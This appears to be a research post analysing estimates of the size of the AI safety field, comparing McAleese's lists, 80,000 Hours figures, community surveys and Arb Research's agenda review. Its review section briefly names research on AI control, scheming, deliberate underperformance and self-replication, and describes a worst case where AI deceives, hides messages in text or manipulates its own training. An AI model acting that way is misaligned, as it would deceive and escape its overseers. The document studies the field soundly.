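The evidence for an undercount is stronger for 2022. The groups McAleese had left out of his first list now have 143 FTE. They would have had about 50 in 2022 if they grew linearly, or all 143 if they were already their present size. The first list therefore missed staff equal to somewhere between a fifth and a half of its total, minus any already counted under "Other". If the second list is equally incomplete, this evidence supports an undercount of at most about 50%, the reader's lower figure. But it can't detect groups missing from both lists, and one commenter thought the 2025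 list left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the count missed people he knew of in academia who worked more or less entirely on AI safety but did not describe themselves that way and belonged to no safety organisation. He also thought the technical list lacked many Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names. He put his own organisation's technical staff at about 18 FTE, compared with 10 in the table. He suggested calling the total "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". McAleese agreed that he had measured this, as a proxy for the size of the field.

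### Inside the AI companies

The figures for the leading AI companies surprised readers most. The 2025 list gives Anthropic 40 FTE, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, which together make up 15% of the technical field. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI made up 20% of it in 2022, so by McAleese's figures their share shrank while all three companies grew rapidly.

When asked how he had arrived at such low numbers, McAleese said he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability and estimated their size from research agendas and publications. He thought he might be underestimating because the companies had grown fast. He also saw a weakness in counting only full-time teams, since many other employees might spend some of their time on safety and together amount to many full-time equivalents.

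McAleese's 2025 estimate for Google DeepMind's safety team was 30 people, but a commenter thought it already had more than 40. After the team's 2024 update, one of its members said that the AGI alignment and frontier safety teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The member considered any total between 30 and 50 defensible, depending on who was counted. Even the higher figure excluded people working on the safety of current products and on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail). McAleese's estimate therefore equals the low end of the range that the team member gave a year earlier.

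Counting whole teams has become harder since then. *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an online review of technical safety research, lists units for oversight, interpretability, risk assessment and loss of control, along with a mitigations group whose tasks include refusal training and banning accounts. Applying McAleese's definition literally would mean deciding how much of the mitigations group's work reduces existential risk. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), who lead the AGI safety team, recall that in 2024 their team did much of the work on the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks. They write that by 2026 this work had spread across "a huge number of teams across Google". Many of those people presumably spend only part of their week on safety. An FTE count should include that time, but outsiders can't determine it from staff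 pages.

OpenAI has reorganised its teams even more. In 2022, McAleese listed 20 technical researchers at the company, but one reader doubted that even 10 worked fully on long-term risks. In 2023, a commenter cited Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, as saying that this team alone had about 20 people. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company placed its safety and research teams under a single vice-president in July 2026. Later that summer, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams each take responsibility for a subject such as biological risk or cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job,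 so a count based on hours worked would not change, although a list of dedicated teams could have one row fewer.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and McAleese's 2025 list has no row for the company.

Correcting the company figures could change the total considerably. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had 100 safety researchers instead of 40 and 30, the total would rise from 604 to 734. Including part-time contributions could raise it further, but the result would depend on which tasks the counter accepted as safety work.

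### Affiliation as the test of relevance

McAleese's definition is based on the purpose of the work, but he could not check the purposes of several hundred people. He instead counted someone if they belonged to an organisation he recognised as doing safety research or, in 2022, if they posted on the Alignment Forum. This method could include an interpretability researcher at Goodfire but leave out someone who writes similar papers in an ordinary computer science department. Leech had objected to the same kind of difference in Farquhar's budget figures.

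People who do little research can also pass the same test. The 2025 total includes 20 FTE from MATS and 10 from the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes, though much of their work is training and supporting other researchers. In 2022, a reader similarly complained that many of the listed members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI did not work on safety. The researcher from that centre who commented in 2025 accepted that there was some overcounting of this sort, but expected the omissions to outweigh it.

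McAleese counted every FTE at a recognised organisation equally and left out everyone else. In 2022 he looked briefly at differences in output using Lotka's law, a rule of thumb that the number of people who publish X articles falls as a power of X. Posts on the Alignment Forum fitted an exponent of 2.3, so for every 80 people with one post, about 16 had two and 6 had three. On this model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of posts, because prolific and occasional authors increase together. McAleese added that more posts need not mean faster progress. A commenter who preferred a steeper rule, Price's law, estimated that 20 out of 400 researchers might be making half the contributions.

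Neither law concerns the kind of work people do. A person testing chatbots for jailbreaks counts the same as one working on agent foundations, so the list is compatible with almost any prior about how hard alignment is. McAleese did not choose organisations by how hard he thought alignment would be. He included both the Alignment Research Center's theorists and security start-ups, so the total includes both groups even for a reader who thinks only one of them is working on the real problem.

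Google DeepMind's safety team has expressed mixed views about whether work on present systems carries over to future ones. Its recent projects include aligning current Gemini models, and Shah and Farquhar think progress there has a good chance of transferring directly to future systems that can speed up AI research. In Farquhar and Shah (2026), *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, they also predict that a good deal of research on today's models will not carry over to the future systems they consider dangerous. They usually have in mind an AI of roughly human intelligence that greatly accelerates progress through advantages such as speed, rather than a superintelligence. They see this focus on future systems as one of the differences between their team and the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. If they are right that so much research will not carry over, many of the 604 should have a weight well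 below 1, even for someone mainly concerned about AI of about human ability.

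## 80,000 Hours: from 300 people to a few thousand

80,000 Hours has published headcounts for AI risk since 2017, mainly as evidence that too few people work on it. That year, Robert Wiblin contrasted "fewer than 100 people" with the billions of dollars going into making AI more powerful. The organisation's current figure is a few thousand. Some of the increase is real growth, but the organisation has also changed its methods and now counts more kinds of work.

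### The first estimate of 300

In August 2022, Hilton estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that around 300 people were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of control over the future. His 90% interval ran from about 100 to about 1,500. Roughly two-thirds of the 300 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy.

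Hilton started from AI Watch, the database that Issa Rice began in October 2017, and guessed what share of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on existential risk. Rice had no firm criteria for inclusion, but he looked for original public work on AI safety, such as a paper, a Facebook post or a substantial comment on someone's blog. He included office managers, though he wasn't sure he should. If he couldn't tell which employees of an AGI company worked on safety, he added everyone he had found there. He also lacked many start and end dates, so people who had left could still look like current staff.

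Other gaps made the database too small. Rice said it was mostly missing individual researchers, former employees and interns. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* had found whole organisations missing, and thought it strange that some of the most visible introductions to AI safety relied on the database. Hilton acknowledged that the data could be an overcount or an undercount, and the top of his interval was fifteen times the bottom.

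One reader asked how there could still be only 300 people after AI had been a priority of effective altruism for most of a decade. Hilton replied that his definition was strict. He wouldn't count the time he had spent writing the profile, or anyone else's work at 80,000 Hours. He also thought that much of the work on lesser harms from AI was not very relevant to existential risk, unlike in biosecurity, where policies against major pandemics also help against the very worst ones.

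### Four exclusions

When Hilton revised the estimate a few months later, he listed four groups he had left out. Only some of these exclusions relate to transfer.

He left out people who were still building their skills, whether as theorists or red-teamers, so the exclusion doesn't depend on a view about which research will prove useful. But its effect on the total is growing. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career guide, cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows this year. If each fellowship lasts three months, that is 500 FTE, not far below McAleese's 604 for the whole technical field in 2025. Some fellows do useful research while they train, so excluding all of them would also leave out some direct work.

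Hilton also excluded machine-learning engineers who build systems that might be used in safety research but aren't mainly designed for it. An engineer who trains a model gets a weight of 0, even if an interpretability team later learns a lot from studying it. At level 5 of Martin's difficulty scale, AI systems have to help researchers improve oversight, so someone who expects alignment to be about that hard has a reason to count part of the engineer's time. Someone who thinks faster AI progress does more harm than good might prefer a negative weight.

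The third exclusion is indirect work. Hilton wrote that much of the wider research on AI safety and ethics seems relevant to existential risk, but he left it out because 80,000 Hours' framework accounts for indirect effort under solvability. The weight of 0 therefore does not mean he thought this work contributed nothing. Someone who sees only the final number may subtract the indirect work twice by also assuming that it achieves nothing.

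Finally, he excluded people working on other problems that might affect AI risk, such as improving how institutions make decisions, preventing war between great powers or building the effective altruism movement. Any help they provide comes through politics and society, so it hardly depends on whether today's alignment techniques will work on stronger models. But the value of their work may depend on how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible and wants governments to stop AI development could see diplomacy between great powers as some of the most useful work.

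All four exclusions favour work aimed directly at the problem. A commenter on the 2022 profile questioned whether this aim was enough, since interpretability and robustness research could make companies confident enough to release powerful systems sooner. A colleague replying on Hilton's behalf expected that people who try to achieve something help bring it about on average, even if they sometimes do the opposite by mistake. This supports giving the field a positive weight on average, but not giving everyone in it the same weight.

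### Three methods and their average

Hilton's revised total was 400 FTE, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. He estimated the amount of technical and governance work in three ways. The first again used AI Watch, this time taking the number of staff and researchers listed at each organisation. The second adapted Leech's filter for academic research, and the third made small changes to McAleese's 2022 list.

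| Method | Technical FTE, mean (90% interval) | Governance FTE, mean (90% interval) | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

He then took the geometric mean of the three results:

- Technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312
- Governance: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

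These add up to 419, which he reported as around 400, with about three-quarters doing technical work. An ordinary average would have given 458, because one unusually high figure raises it more than it raises a geometric mean.

The highest technical estimate is three times the lowest, mostly because the methods treat academics differently. AI Watch and McAleese's list both start from named people or organisations, and their totals differ by one FTE. This agreement is partly luck, because AI Watch gives nearly twice as many governance staff and correspondingly fewer technical researchers. In the method adapted from Leech, Hilton also started with organisations, but then added a share of academic computer science and of relevant work in other disciplines. This produced a technical estimate 313 FTE higher than the one from McAleese's list. It was also the least certain estimate, with the top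 of its interval about 15 times the bottom, compared with 7 times for AI Watch and 5 times for McAleese.

This method is poorly suited to Hilton's decision to leave out indirect work, because Leech designed his filter to measure how much research done for other reasons would help with AGI. Hilton said he had adjusted Leech's proportions to match his own definitions, so in principle the 580 covers only academics who work directly on existential risk. But the proportion of a whole discipline that meets that test is hard to guess without looking at what individual people do.

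Because Hilton averaged the methods, this problem has only a modest effect on his total. Dropping the academic estimate and using only AI Watch and McAleese's list gives 229 technical and 111 governance FTE, or 340 altogether, which is about a fifth below his total.

Averaging works best when several methods measure the same thing with different errors. These three partly measure different groups of people, so their average falls between their definitions and doesn't match any of them. Hilton seems to have accepted this. He wanted a number that would be accurate across a range of plausible definitions, and he included uncertainty about the definitions in his interval.

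McAleese's 2022 post also reached a rounded total of 400, but it doesn't independently support Hilton's estimate because Hilton used McAleese's list as one of his three inputs.

Hilton separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles, such as operations. He calculated the ratio of researchers to staff at organisations with enough data in AI Watch and applied it to the rest. His mean estimate was 770 FTE, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. On the central figures, the total number of people employed by the field would be nearly three times the number working directly on the problem, but the interval is too wide to conclude much more.

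Later readers sometimes left out the definition. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* describes the 400 as researchers working directly on AI alignment, but about a quarter of them worked on governance, strategy or advocacy. Hilton counted the others if they did technical safety work.

### Why Hilton stopped after two days

The earlier estimate of 300 had taken three or four hours. Hilton spent about two days on the new one and thought more work would not improve it enough to affect anyone's decisions. He couldn't easily fix the errors in the underlying data, and extra time would not settle the subjective question of whom to count. An increase from 300 to 400 was proportionally large, but the field was highly neglected at either size, and no correction he considered plausible would have changed that.

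This is a good argument when the comparison is with AI development as a whole. In the 2022 Twitter thread that McAleese cites, Benjamin Todd estimated that there were more than 100,000 capabilities researchers. Even the top of Hilton's interval is at most 1% of that.

It is weaker for someone comparing two problems of similar importance. By 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb, joining a field of 200 people does five times as much good as joining a field of 1,000, and a difference that large could easily change which problem looks best.

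Hilton's conclusion also didn't say how large the field should be. A commenter pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese answered in 2025 that at least a few thousand FTE seemed necessary, judging by the resources it took to solve similar problems in the past.

### From 1,100 to "a few thousand"

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an 80,000 Hours profile by Fenwick and Qureshi (2025), estimates that there are "a few thousand people working on major AI risks now". This figure uses a looser definition of the field, since not all of these people focus on AI systems that might try to take power from people. The profile also cites a 2022 estimate of 300 people and the 1,100 from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Fenwick and Qureshi suspect that the 1,100 is an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly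 brand themselves as working on AI safety.

Fenwick and Qureshi show no calculation for this. The only footnote in the passage supports a comparison with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with around 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Their criticism of the 1,100 figure is slightly too strong, since McAleese's list includes teams at general AI companies and university centres with broad interests. But the list leaves out most people whose employer has no visible connection to AI safety.

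In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) repeats the estimate and adds that the World Health Organization employs more than 8,000 people. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours accepts that some other serious problems, such as factory farming, are more neglected than AI in absolute terms. It ranks AI higher largely because of the scale of the risks, so its case now depends less on the field being tiny.

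Todd has given a similar figure for misalignment alone. When a reader of his newsletter asked how many people worked on each kind of AI risk, he replied that he was pretty confident the number for misalignment was "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He based this on knowing the organisations in the field, and thought many of the other major risks received less attention. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but had not published them. His estimate of the number of technical researchers jumped from 100 to 300 in 2022, which is a reason for some caution.

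If Todd is right, at least 2,000 people work on misalignment alone. That is nearly twice McAleese's total, which also includes people working on misuse and other risks. The best evidence for a number this high comes from BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 7,000 people have taken part in these courses, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had 1,100 people, about nine in ten would have taken part in a BlueDot course. Even if the field had grown by 30% since McAleese's count, the share would be about 70%. It is much more likely that the field is larger than 1,100, that the BlueDot figure is based on a broader definition of an AI safety role, or both.

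Several things could explain the gap between McAleese's 1,100 and "a few thousand". McAleese's figures for the AI companies were probably low, and a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed to a very large social-science literature on AI governance. Support staff alone could also account for the gap. Applying Hilton's ratio of complementary to direct roles to McAleese's 1,100 gives a total of about 3,100. This is only an illustration, since the ratio is very uncertain and McAleese may have already counted some support staff. Still, one person could estimate 1,100 and another "a few thousand" without disagreeing about how much research is being done.

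### What the broader count assumes about transfer

Fenwick and Qureshi's description of technical safety covers most of the difficulty scale, with examples ranging from RLHF and Constitutional AI, through scalable oversight and interpretability, to using formal methods to prove that a model will behave as intended. They mostly avoid the word "alignment" because people define it in so many ways. Their estimate therefore counts people trying to reduce major risks from AI, and gives little indication of how many are trying to align a superintelligence.

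In the same profile, 80,000 Hours warns that methods such as RLHF might stop working once people can no longer judge a model's output, and presents scalable oversight as a possible solution. A footnote adds that RLHF may also have sped up AI development, though companies might have pursued it anyway for commercial reasons. These arguments imply that some of the people in the count should have a low or even negative weight.

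In the profile, Fenwick and Qureshi also address the objection that future AI will be too different for present research to help. They argue that critics of deep learning have often been wrong about its limits, and that powerful systems may arrive before 2030 and share important features with current ones. Even if today's methods become obsolete, they think an established research community would be better prepared and much governance work would remain useful.

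These replies mainly address the possibility that something other than deep learning produces the first dangerous systems. The people with the strictest counts usually worry instead about a sharp left turn, in which deep learning itself outgrows earlier safety methods. A short timeline does little to answer that concern. The argument about having a research community ready still applies, but it resembles the very weak form of Leech's hypothesis, that present work can help even if none of its technical results carry over.

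### How much of the increase is growth

The published figure has risen in three steps since 2022. If "a few thousand" is taken as 3,000 for illustration, the increase is tenfold.

| Step | Multiplied by | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 400 | 1.33 | Hilton used more sources and methods |
| 400 to 1,100 | 2.75 | The field grew between 2022 and 2025, and McAleese's second list was more complete |
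| 1,100 to 3,000 | 2.73 | Fenwick and Qureshi included people outside the listed organisations |

Hilton said the first increase was meant as a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. His estimate for the technical side rose from about 200 to 300, while governance and advocacy stayed at about 100.

Most of the measurable growth occurred in the second step. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* attributes the rise in people working on AI safety partly to new entrants and partly to existing groups changing focus, as when the research organisation Rethink Priorities started a think tank on AI policy. Both add to the hours spent on AI. But the factor of 2.75 is too high as a measure of growth, because McAleese's first list missed groups that already existed and his second counted non-technical institutes more generously.

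The last step comes mainly from a change in definition. The two figures are close together in time, and Fenwick and Qureshi say they went above 1,100 because of missing organisations rather than recent hiring. They also refer to people, while McAleese used full-time equivalents, so someone who spends half their time on AI risk may count as one person instead of half. Some of the increase may be real growth in places that McAleese's lists cover poorly. In a reply on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he suspected that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations linked to effective altruism.

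80,000 Hours has sometimes described the growth as larger than its sources support. In its fieldbuilding guide, it says the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, including people in policy work. The 2017 figure may be Todd's estimate of about 30, which covered only technical researchers. If so, the comparable figure for 2025 is McAleese's 604, and the technical field would have grown about twentyfold, or by 1,900%.

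These distinctions matter more than the total to someone deciding whether to join. By 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb, tenfold growth since 2022 would mean a newcomer now achieves a tenth as much as one did then. If only the second step was real growth, a newcomer achieves at least 36% as much. Most of the people added by the other two steps were already there in 2022, when 80,000 Hours put the total at 300.

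## Community surveys and reviews of research agendas

Leech, McAleese and Hilton each used their own judgment to decide whose work to count. Others have asked researchers directly, or sorted the field by research agenda and recorded how hard a version of the alignment problem each agenda is meant to address.

### Asking people what they work on

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a figure of 450 people working on AI safety in 2021, out of about 2,000 highly engaged members of the effective altruism movement. That is more than McAleese's own total of 363 FTE for the whole field in 2022, and several times the estimate of fewer than 100 full-time technical researchers in 2021.

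All these figures could be right. The 450 figure counts people rather than full-time equivalents, and "working on AI safety" could cover an office manager, a policy analyst or a student writing a thesis. It also leaves out anyone outside the movement, including most of Leech's academics. It is therefore probably too high as a count of movement members doing technical research, and it can't be used as a total for everyone whose work helps.

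A census on the Effective Altruism Forum was aimed more widely, at everyone interested in working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, whether through operations, governance, engineering, technical research or field-building. Its purpose was recruitment, though people already in the field could take part. Respondents only had to give a name, an email address and a LinkedIn page or CV, and the organisers offered to share their answers with over 100 potential employers and co-founders. 80,000 Hours now collects the same information through its user portal.

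A headcount based on this census would include people who hope to become researchers, whom Hilton deliberately left out. It would also tend to miss people who are happy in their current jobs, at Google DeepMind for example, because they have little reason to send a CV to a hundred other employers.

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research team, ran a short anonymous survey of alignment researchers in early 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported answers from about 125 of them in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. AE Studio also surveyed the wider effective altruism community. Berg (2024) gives a combined total of about 375 people in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, so roughly 250 must have answered the second survey.

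The 125 researchers equal 45% of McAleese's technical total for 2022 and 21% of his total for 2025. That would be a good response rate if they all came from his lists, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether they did.

AE Studio advertised its *Survey for alignment researchers* on the Alignment Forum and at first donated $40 to alignment organisations for each response. The form took 10 to 20 minutes, so the survey put the rate at $120 to $240 per researcher-hour. Respondents could vote on which charity should benefit. This approach probably appealed most to people who already read the forum and thought well of such organisations. On 9 March, after this and associated surveys had raised about $10,000, AE Studio paused donations for later responses.

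### Researchers who think the field is not on track

AE Studio reported that respondents generally did not believe that current alignment research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing research agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. Its website puts the result more strongly, stating that fewer than one in ten "top alignment researchers" believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. With 125 respondents, that is at most 12 people. Because the survey was open and anonymous, it can't establish that the respondents were top researchers.

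These respondents counted themselves as alignment researchers but doubted that the field's work was enough. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment can therefore still define "alignment researcher" broadly.

The answers also don't show how hard the respondents thought alignment was. A field can be off track because it has too few people, too little time or the wrong agendas. Lack of time was probably not the whole explanation, because the respondents generally did not expect AGI within five years. Their doubts about coverage suggest that many were unhappy with the choice of agendas.

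AE Studio has a stake in that last finding, because its research strategy, which it calls the "neglected approaches" approach, is to look for good ideas that other researchers have overlooked. This is no reason to dismiss the answers, but AE Studio chose the questions and decided which results to put first.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents were impressively accurate at predicting how promising the research community would find various technical directions. So their doubts about the field probably don't come from misjudging what their colleagues value.

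The term "alignment researcher" is used loosely. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of quick polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, used for comparison a panel of 15 alignment researchers that included the blogger Scott Alexander and the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo. Both have thought about the subject, but they would probably not appear on a list of technical staff.

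### Agendas sorted by the difficulty they target

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), co-written by Gavin Leech, sorts the field by research agenda instead of by employer. It is the third in a yearly series and covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. Most of its roughly 70 agendas have an estimated range of full-time equivalents (FTE). Many also have a target case, the part of the range of possible alignment difficulty that the agenda aims to help with.

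The labels are the reviewers' best guesses and follow a scheme from the researcher Richard Ngo. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They then asked 10 friends to read the draft and 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise.

Researchers can therefore correct their classification, and some have. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) listed work by Alex Altair and others as worst-case, with an estimate of 1 to 10 FTE. A commenter who knew the project replied that it was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case" and had averaged 2 FTE that year. The reviewers accepted the corrections.

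Arb Research defines three cases:

- In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects how it really reaches its answers, training does not produce stable hidden goals, and models find it hard to deceive people without practice. Alignment is also easier to achieve than the capabilities that would make AI dangerous.
- In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people at the first attempt. They may also hide messages in ordinary text or manipulate their own training.
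- The pessimistic case is anything in between.

The entries often use the label "average", which the definitions don't mention. It seems to mean much the same as "optimistic". The reviewers say that iterative alignment, which trains models by adjusting their output, relies on almost exactly the assumptions in the optimistic case, and they label one branch of it "average".

The totals below are the sums of the ranges in Arb Research's entries. Three entries are listed as "100+" and count as 100 in both the low and high totals.

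| Target case | Agendas and their FTE ranges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Safeguards around deployed models, capability tests and red teaming (100+ each); synthetic training data (50–150); splitting a model's activity into separate concepts (50–100); tracing behaviour to training data (30–60); steering a model's internal activity (20–100); better human feedback data and miscellaneous tests (20–50 each); AE Studio's neglected approaches (15); monitoring written reasoning and protecting openly released models (10–100 each); filtering training data and tests of autonomy (10–50 each); using weak models to supervise strong ones (2–20) | 547–1,145 |
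| Pessimistic | Models' values (30); tests for scheming (30–60); removing dangerous knowledge, misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training, lie detection, weapons tests and tests for deliberate underperformance (10–50 each); strange model behaviour (5–20); AI without goals of its own and theories of goals that apply to any hardware (1–10 each) | 117–380 |
| Worst | Reverse-engineering neural networks (100–200); tests for deception (30–80); tests of whether models understand their situation (30–70); extracting hidden knowledge (20–40); AI with formal guarantees (10–100); how structure forms during training (10–50); matching networks to causal models (10–30); tests for self-replication (10–20); AI control (5–50); brain-like AGI (1–5); AI that keeps its goals when it modifies itself, formal explanations of networks and formal models of agents' behaviour (1–10 each) | 229–675 |
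| Mixed | Other interpretability (30–60); tools for aligning several AIs (10–15); alignment of larger systems such as institutions (5–10) | 45–85 |
| Unsorted | 22 other agendas | 204–587 |

The searchable version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists no target case for 22 agendas, including pragmatic interpretability, which has 30 to 60 FTE. If all 22 aimed at the worst case, the total for that case would rise to between 433 and 1,262 FTE.

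The table also leaves out iterative alignment as a whole. Arb Research puts it at more than 500 FTE "in some sense", mostly in the teams that refine models after their initial training. That is almost as large as McAleese's estimate for the entire technical field. Adding 500 FTE would nearly double the low end of the average case, from 547 to 1,047.

It also shows how much a survey's result depends on where the organisers recruit. An announcement on the Alignment Forum probably reaches few of these engineers. If 500 of them had answered AE Studio's survey and half had thought today's methods were good enough, the share of respondents with that view would have risen from under 10% to about 42%. The engineers' opinions could be quite different from this assumption, but AE Studio's result covers only people who saw the survey and chose to answer it.

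### How much the agendas overlap

The totals are too high to use as headcounts because, as Arb Research warns, people and work can appear under more than one agenda. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind appears under capability tests, tests for scheming and tests of situational awareness, so her work falls in all three target cases. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability have the same ten names and the same range of 30 to 60 FTE.

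People named under more than one agenda are probably counted more than once. Dividing each person's time between agendas would avoid this, but the reviewers don't describe doing so, and they could hardly have done it from public information in two hours per entry.

Comparison with McAleese's list gives a rough idea of the overlap. The table's rows add up to between 1,142 and 2,872 FTE, or 1.9 to 4.8 times his 604. For interpretability alone, the review's 14 agendas add up to between 384 and 934 FTE, compared with 122 in his list. Double counting can't explain all of the difference, because Arb Research includes academics whom McAleese missed, and he put some interpretability researchers into other categories.

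Suppose, for illustration, that both sources cover the same people and that overlap inflates every target case equally. Scaling the totals down to 604 then gives:

| Target case | Scaled from low ends | Scaled from high ends |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 289 | 241 |
| Pessimistic | 62 | 80 |
| Worst | 121 | 142 |
| Mixed | 24 | 18 |
| Unsorted | 108 | 123 |

On these assumptions, about 120 to 140 FTE work on agendas aimed at the worst case. This range is narrow because of the scaling, so it should not inspire much confidence. If the worst case were at one end of its range and the other cases at the opposite end, its share of the FTE on agendas with one of the three main labels could be as low as 13% or as high as 50%.

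Overlap probably also differs between the cases. Interpretability has many closely related entries, and its largest agenda is labeled worst-case. If the reviewers counted interpretability researchers more times than other researchers, the scaled figure for the worst case is too high.

### What the review's search misses

Overlap inflates the totals, but gaps in the search reduce them. The reviewers collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, among other sources. This search could easily miss a robustness researcher who avoids those three terms and isn't one of the 120, the kind of person Leech had set out to count in 2020.

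The reviewers also relied on public information, and they admit that they mostly captured work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. This could leave out private research at companies and early theoretical work. They warn that someone's absence is not strong evidence that their research is irrelevant.

The review has grown from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the increase both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search. It estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, close to McAleese's 21%, so most of the increase between 2024 and 2025 must have come from the more thorough search.

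Some entries contained errors. A commenter from AE Studio noticed that the entry on the company's work linked to three real papers under nonexistent titles and cited a critique that appeared to be invented. The reviewers had used language models for some of the processing, though they said they had written the review themselves. The entry now has the correct titles. Readers cannot check an FTE estimate by following a link, as they can a title.

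### Worst-case agendas that study present models

Current-model work accounts for 215 to 540 of the 229 to 675 FTE in the worst-case agendas, even though level 8 on Martin's difficulty scale requires theory worked out in advance. This work includes reverse-engineering neural networks, AI control, and tests for deception and self-replication. AI with formal guarantees adds another 10 to 100 FTE, and research on brain-like AGI adds 1 to 5. The three remaining agendas, which are the most mathematical, together have 3 to 30 FTE.

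The case a researcher targets is therefore a poor guide to whether they do foundational work and to how hard they expect alignment to be. They may think alignment will probably be easy and still prepare for the worst case, because extra help seems most valuable there.

The labels are closer to the weights in the effective headcount formula because they describe the conditions under which each kind of work is meant to help. But they record only an agenda's aims, and its methods may still fail. Arb Research's entry on reverse engineering links to a critique called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Someone who agreed with it could accept the worst-case label and still give the 100 to 200 FTE in that agenda a low weight. If they also expected no other current-model work to transfer, at most 135 of the 675 FTE would remain, 100 of them working on formal guarantees.

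## Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 claim that nobody was on track, made by an optimist

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, published on 29 March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed most alignment research as inadequate but expected the problem to be solvable. Others who dismiss most of this research often expect alignment to be extremely hard. Aschenbrenner later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

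### 300 researchers and 100,000 others

Aschenbrenner took his figure of 300 full-time technical safety researchers from McAleese's first list and found it plausible "if we're counting generously". He compared it with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, a guess based partly on the 30,000 people who attended one conference in 2021. He rounded the ratio to 300 to 1.

He also estimated how many people worked on alignment at the leading laboratories:

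| Laboratory | Alignment staff, early 2023 | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 7, on the scalable alignment team | About 400 |
| DeepMind | 10 to 20, on scalable alignment | More than 1,000 |
| Google Brain | Almost none | No figure |
| Anthropic | 20 to 30, including interpretability | Somewhat over 100 |

These estimates were an outsider's impressions, and he said he had no great numbers for DeepMind. They total between 37 and 57, a range that includes the 55 people McAleese had listed at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic a few months earlier. McAleese listed 20 people at OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner's figure differs because he counted only one team there. In a comment on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, McAleese wrote that the small size of this team was what surprised him most in it.

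The ratio of 300 to 1 is less reliable than it looks, because Aschenbrenner treated everyone else in machine learning as a capabilities researcher. One commenter, Charlie Guthmann, described a friend whose doctoral research was mostly about how models behave in situations unlike their training data. The friend barely knew of the AI safety community and would not call himself a safety researcher, so he would be counted as a capabilities researcher. Another commenter suspected that the friend was only doing routine checks to improve performance.

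Leech's problem applies here too. With the earlier illustrative values for his filter, about 925 of the 100,000 would be doing work that helps with long-term safety. Counting them with the 300 instead changes the ratio to about 80 to 1. The field would still be tiny in comparison, but the 300 would leave out three-quarters of the people doing relevant work.

### What he set aside

Aschenbrenner wrote about what he called scalable alignment, which means much the same as superintelligent alignment. He imagined a future GPT-7 that helps run a business and proposes a plan too complicated for anyone to follow. The owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any laws. Current training methods depend on people noticing bad behaviour, which they can't do if they don't understand the plan. He thought the hard part was getting a superhuman system to reliably do what its operator tells it, rather than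 working out what people's values are. In his sense of the word, an aligned AI makes paperclips if its user wants as many paperclips as possible.

Aschenbrenner wanted research that tackled the alignment problem directly, had a plausible path to a solution within a few years, and combined thinking about superhuman systems with experiments on existing ones. Almost none of the research he looked at met all three conditions.

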